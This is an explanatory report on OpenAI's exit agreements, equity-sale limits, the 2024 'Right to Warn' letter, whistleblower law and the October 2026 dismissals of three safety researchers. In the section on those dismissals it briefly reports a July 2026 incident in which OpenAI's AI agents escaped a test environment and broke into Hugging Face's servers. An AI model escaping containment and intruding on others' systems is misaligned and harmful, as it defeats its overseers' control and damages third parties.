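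One participant was not fully persuaded and worried mainly that OpenAI had failed to release many key people, who could not say so if they were still under the ban. An early version of the post had counted at least 12 former employees working on AI policy and six working on safety evaluations. A later version omitted several people named as examples after they reported that they had never signed. Hilton, who had been released by then, argued that people in such jobs already had good reason not to disparage a company in public, since they needed to look impartial. He doubted that the agreement had constrained their official work. The participant replied that outsiders could not tell an official's honest restraint from a contractual duty. This is a good argument for officials to disclose such agreements, but it is not evidence that OpenAI kept any of them under one.

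In April 2025, Hilton joined a brief that accused OpenAI of betraying its mission. Markov called the chief executive a liar in the same filing. OpenAI's published response did not invoke the exit agreements.

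## Share sales, the right to warn and whistleblower law, June 2024 to December 2026

OpenAI's memo of May 2024 protected former staff from losing their vested units, but the company still decided who could sell them and how many. In June, CNBC reported that in at least two tender offers, OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million of units each and former employees up to $2 million. OpenAI had told Piper that both groups sold at the same price, but under these limits a former employee with $5 million of units had to keep most of them, while a current employee with the same amount could sell them all.

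Later that month, OpenAI changed the rules and told equity holders that current and former staff would have the same sales limit and take part in sales at the same time, according to CNBC. This removed the main disadvantage of having left, although OpenAI could change the policy more easily than a contract.

Former staff could still be unable to sell their shares in 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *'I'm just stuck'*, interviewed Andrew Ho, a researcher who had left OpenAI that July after eight months there, holding about $700,000 in shares. He said he could not legally sell them until OpenAI had listed on the stock market and the lock-up, a period after a listing when insiders may not sell, had ended. The shares made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth. Ho did not describe the restriction as a punishment, and limits on selling before a listing are ordinary at private companies.

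Ho's case also suggests that the ban on criticism had lost its force. Within a day of announcing his departure, he posted on X advising his former colleagues to sell in a tender offer if they were eligible. He wrote that the leading AI companies were overvalued and that the price could plausibly fall by half. Under the early 2024 exit agreement, such a post might have put his shares at risk.

### The open letter of June 2024

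On 4 June 2024, the day Kokotajlo published his statement about resigning, he and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies released an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI and two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked there.

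thezvi, who reprinted the letter, took this anonymity as a sign that OpenAI was not doing well on open criticism, while noting that the signatories were a small share of its staff. It is good evidence that the four feared something and weaker evidence that OpenAI would have punished them. Nanda, who signed under his own name while working at DeepMind, said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He wanted to make clear that the demand applied to every leading AI company.

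The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, yet had only weak duties to share this with governments and none to share it with civil society. That left employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The law may protect an employee who reports that a company lied to its investors, but usually not one who thinks a legal product launch is reckless.

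The letter called on AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism in which staff may also raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
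4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle went further than OpenAI's promise of the previous month. Excluding a critic from a tender offer would not cancel any units, but it would hinder a vested benefit. The second principle required more than the Safety and Security Committee OpenAI had set up a week earlier, which included many of its own directors, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. The signatories did not think that special arrangements within a company could replace outside oversight.

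Most of the argument was about the fourth principle. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed that public discussion of AGI risk was vital and that professions which manage serious risks tend to develop some kind of whistleblower protection. But he thought disclosing confidential information from a leading AI company could be "outright dangerous", however good the motive, and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. He thought a narrower request, covering discussion of risks without confidential material, would have been enough.

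He also feared for the trust between safety staff and their employers. He wrote that people at AI companies had long been free to talk in public about the chance that AI would destroy humanity, and that company leaders had supported this on the single condition that employees did not share secrets. If safety researchers claimed a right to break that condition, companies might tell them less or stop hiring them.

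The letter did limit such disclosures. Its signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. Achiam's "carte blanche" is therefore fairly accurate for a company without a working process, but too strong where one exists. The letter did not specify who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. thezvi, who sympathised with the signatories, thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial but that the fourth was "asking a lot" and not obviously a good idea.

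He was less sure that OpenAI punished people only for sharing secrets. Aschenbrenner, the safety researcher who refused exit papers that spring, said he had written a memo about poor protection against espionage and sent it to the board after a major security incident. He said OpenAI gave him a formal warning for sending it. When OpenAI later fired him, it cited a document he had shared with outside researchers, from which he said he had removed anything confidential. He also said he was told that he would have received only a warning if he hadn't sent the security memo. More than a week after Aschenbrenner made this public, thezvi had seen no denial from OpenAI, but the account is still only Aschenbrenner's. If it is right, he got into trouble for taking a concern to the board, as Achiam would have wanted him to do.

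### The complaint to the SEC and OpenAI's new policy

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive government rewards for some successful tips. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede people who want to report possible violations of securities law.

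The exit papers of 2024 support the allegation about rewards, because they made former employees waive any money from a charge filed with a government agency. They offer less support for the allegation about consent, which may have rested on other agreements. OpenAI could not have used its status as a private company as a defense, because in 2023 the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements with a similar waiver. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. No outcome of the complaint is publicly known.

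Later that month, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to Altman, asking among other things whether OpenAI would stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements. Altman wrote on X on 1 August that the company had "voided" those terms in May, along with the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. "Voided" is a stronger word than OpenAI had used in some of its messages to former staff, and it does not account for the mutual clauses.

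In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. It gave staff an anonymous hotline, confirmed that they could go to government agencies and prohibited retaliation. The signatories of the open letter had also wanted a route to an independent expert organisation and, as a last resort, to the public.

### Whom the law protects

A company's own policy gives a dismissed employee little to rely on in court. Whistleblower law offers more protection, but only to people who report certain things to certain recipients. Three sets of rules matter most for staff at OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, and one is still a proposal.

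| | Whom it protects | For reporting what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| General California law | Employees | Violations of the law | Government, law enforcement, or people inside the company with suitable authority |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with suitable authority |
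| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Congress, the US attorney general, regulators, law enforcement, or people inside the company with suitable authority |

SB 53 partly addresses the open letter's complaint that the law protected only reports of illegal acts, but it sets a high threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, as *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out. SB 53 also excludes most of a company's workforce, so an engineer who came across a danger while working on an ordinary product might not be protected.

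The federal bill, the U.S. Congress's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would reach further. It has sponsors from both parties, led by Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. It uses the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have not read those words to require a catastrophe. A whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief in the danger, and would then have to show that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's retaliation. Remedies include getting the job back and double back pay.

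Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several weaknesses in it. Their main concern is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had dealt with it badly, and the company could call almost any response appropriate. They also want the bill to mention equity explicitly. This matters for someone in Kokotajlo's position because double back pay would not replace lost units.

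The bill probably would not have helped Kokotajlo. It would stop an employer from using a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report, and from forcing such a dispute into private arbitration, as OpenAI's exit agreement did. But Kokotajlo had made no such report when OpenAI asked him to sign. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company in public, which the bill does not protect. Gitau and colleagues recommend adding a ban on agreements that discourage people from reporting, modelled on the SEC's rule. They also recommend protecting public disclosure where other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent, similar to the open letter's fourth principle.

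The Senate referred the bill to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions in May 2025, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still lists it there. In June 2026 Grassley and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) records that the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. It is unclear whether the final version will include the amendment. Rep. Obernolte's office's discussion draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. None of these proposals is known to have become law by early December 2026,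 and any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The limits of these rules became important around 1 October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident that July in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an AI-testing nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

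OpenAI first said that the three researchers had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). It later alleged a pattern of misconduct and a breach of trust. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

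The three published a joint letter on 8 October denying that they had dealt improperly with METR or leaked concerns about a new model to the press. They wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were making colleagues afraid to speak. According to Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and their own posts, each was given a different reason. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. The reason given to Wang was that she had opened an executive's email. She said that the company had given her access for recruiting work and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

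OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three shared or with whom. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. That would be a more understandable reason for alarm than a conversation about safety tests, but nobody has established which of the three, if any, it involved. The two sides' accounts still conflicted on 23 October, when EconoTimes published *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

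Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called the dismissals "outrageous" and said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) accused the company of hypocrisy. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The charge depends on the researchers' account, however. If Korbak stayed within what OpenAI had authorised, the dismissal is hard to reconcile with the accord. If he went beyond it, there may be no contradiction, since a company can invite evaluators in and still insist on deciding what they see.

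An unfair dismissal can still be legal. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, wrote soon after the news broke that California law generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report within their company, but not those who go to the press or to private groups. He knew of no law that protected disclosure to an outside AI safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He said he would wait until more was known before judging whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

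Bullock's reading fits the table above, where no row lists a private evaluator among the recipients. The federal bill would not add one. It would help any of the three only if they had also reported a substantial and specific danger inside the company or to the government, and could show that the report contributed to their dismissal. Balesni may have the best chance of arguing this, since he says he worked with senior executives and the board on a commitment to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. But promoting a safety policy is different from reporting a danger, and OpenAI would say it dismissed him for something else. The bill would also not protect METR's own staff against a developer whose model they test, because, as Gitau and colleagues note, people who test a model for an outside organisation are neither employees nor contractors of its developer.

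The 2026 case is about who may share confidential information, so it would have arisen even if OpenAI had never asked anyone to sign a non-disparagement clause. Kokotajlo had revealed no secrets, and OpenAI asked him to give up criticism that didn't rely on any. Korbak, Balesni and Wang lost their jobs over what they had allegedly done with inside information, but about a week later they were criticising OpenAI by name, and the company defended its decision in response.
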